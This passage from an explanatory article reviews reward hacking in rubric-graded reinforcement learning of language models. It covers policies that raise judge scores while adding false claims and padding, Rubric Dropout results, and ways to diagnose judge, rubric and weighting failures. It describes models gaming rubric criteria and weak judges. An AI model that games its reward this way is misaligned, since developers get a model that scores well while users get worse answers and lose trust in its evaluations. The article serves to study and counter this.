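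The way the rubrics were weighted probably explains this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the policy went from including 27.6% of the required content to including 42.5%, but the share of criteria it met on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

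Safety disclaimers, a proxy for safety, show the problem most clearly. The share of required disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any type, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality but didn't eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the loss in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it was 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the stronger one.

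### Training on a random part of the rubric

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, any trick that satisfies one of its criteria keeps earning reward. Shan and Shao compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. Standard dropout reduces overfitting in neural networks by switching off random units during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to rubrics by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step.

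All 16 answers to a prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria, or group-relative training would compare scores from different tests. Dropout leaves the weight of each criterion unchanged on average, so it works by adding noise. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 5 points, but the first is either 10 or 0, while the second usually stays between 3 and 7. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

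They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the models' answers to new questions using new rubrics. The medical questions and rubrics came from the hard part of HealthBench, and the science ones came from ResearchQA.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's independent score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In science, the independent score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The table shows the average independent score between steps 400 and 600.

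| Subject | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout needs no extra judge calls, and at these two rates it never lowered the full-rubric score on the training questions by more than 0.6 points. But ignoring too much of the rubric did harm. With 60% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 points lower in medicine than it did without dropout.

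The medical gains may be no larger than chance differences between runs. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. With 50% dropout, one run scored 26.2 and the other scored 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The six- to seven-point gains for the largest model in science are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

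Dropout also only slows the decline. With 50% dropout, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped training without dropout at the peak would get a model scoring 67.5%, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

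Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, the requirement disappears in only a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and ignoring whole groups. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but they ran the setting with the largest gain twice, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

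Another method gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. In medicine it scored 27.0, below the 28.2 from unmodified training. One suggested explanation is that it puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

Dropout would be risky for a safety criterion, because an unsafe answer loses no reward for being unsafe in the training steps that ignore that criterion. Yang and colleagues mention that developers could exempt essential criteria from dropout, but the paper doesn't test this. Any gate should probably stay on at every step.

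### Matching the remedy to the failure

*Rubric Dropout* doesn't isolate what caused the fall in quality. The growing gap between its two judges suggests judging errors, but missing criteria or the weighted sum could also have contributed. The table lists the studies that separate these causes more cleanly.

| Failure | Isolated by | Better judge | New criteria | Different weights or thresholds |
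|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge credits what is absent | Mahmoud and colleagues, by changing only the judge; Wang and colleagues, by planting biases | Helps most | Helps if they are easier to check | Little help |
| The rubric omits what matters | Mahmoud and colleagues, by removing the rubric from strong judges | Helps only with the judge's own errors | Necessary | Little help until the criteria exist |
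| Points on one criterion buy back a failure on another | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by changing only how the criteria combine | No help | Helps if they act as vetoes | Helps most |

Credit that the judge gives by mistake can also lift an answer above a minimum. A maximum near the proxy point might help, though none of these studies tested one. Switching to an even more expensive judge might bring little improvement, because GPT-OSS-120B graded about as accurately as the members of the panel when measured against human experts.

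Developers can also make the criteria easier to judge. More than a third of the wrong credits involved criteria with several parts, which the judge could check separately. But if each part earns its own points, an answer gets credit for meeting half a requirement. It is better to have a program award the points only when every part passes.

Changing the weights in the medical rubrics would probably not have been enough. The trained model gained 14.9 percentage points on required content and lost only 2.0 on errors and unwanted content, so the criteria for errors and unwanted content would have needed about 88% of the total weight before it scored below the original model. This is only a rough guide, because a policy trained with different weights would have behaved differently. Scores on the existing criteria barely reflected the drop in accuracy and relevance that the panel saw, so the rubrics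 needed new criteria, such as a check on every factual claim.

However, adding ordinary criteria makes it easier for a model to compensate for failing a critical one, because each addition reduces the critical criterion's share of the total weight. A new criterion for something essential should therefore work as a veto, as in CARE, or belong to a group that earns points only if all its criteria are met.

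A developer can look for each failure in saved answers from early and late in training. If a stronger judge using the same rubric finds less improvement than the training judge did, the problem is probably in the training judge. If the stronger judge scores the late answers higher with the rubric but the early ones higher without it, the problem is in the rubric or the formula. The developer can then recalculate the scores from the same judgments with a veto on each essential criterion. If the early answers now score higher, the formula was letting high scores on other criteria make up for serious failures. If the late answers still score higher, the rubric is probably missing something, and people will have to read the answers to find out what.
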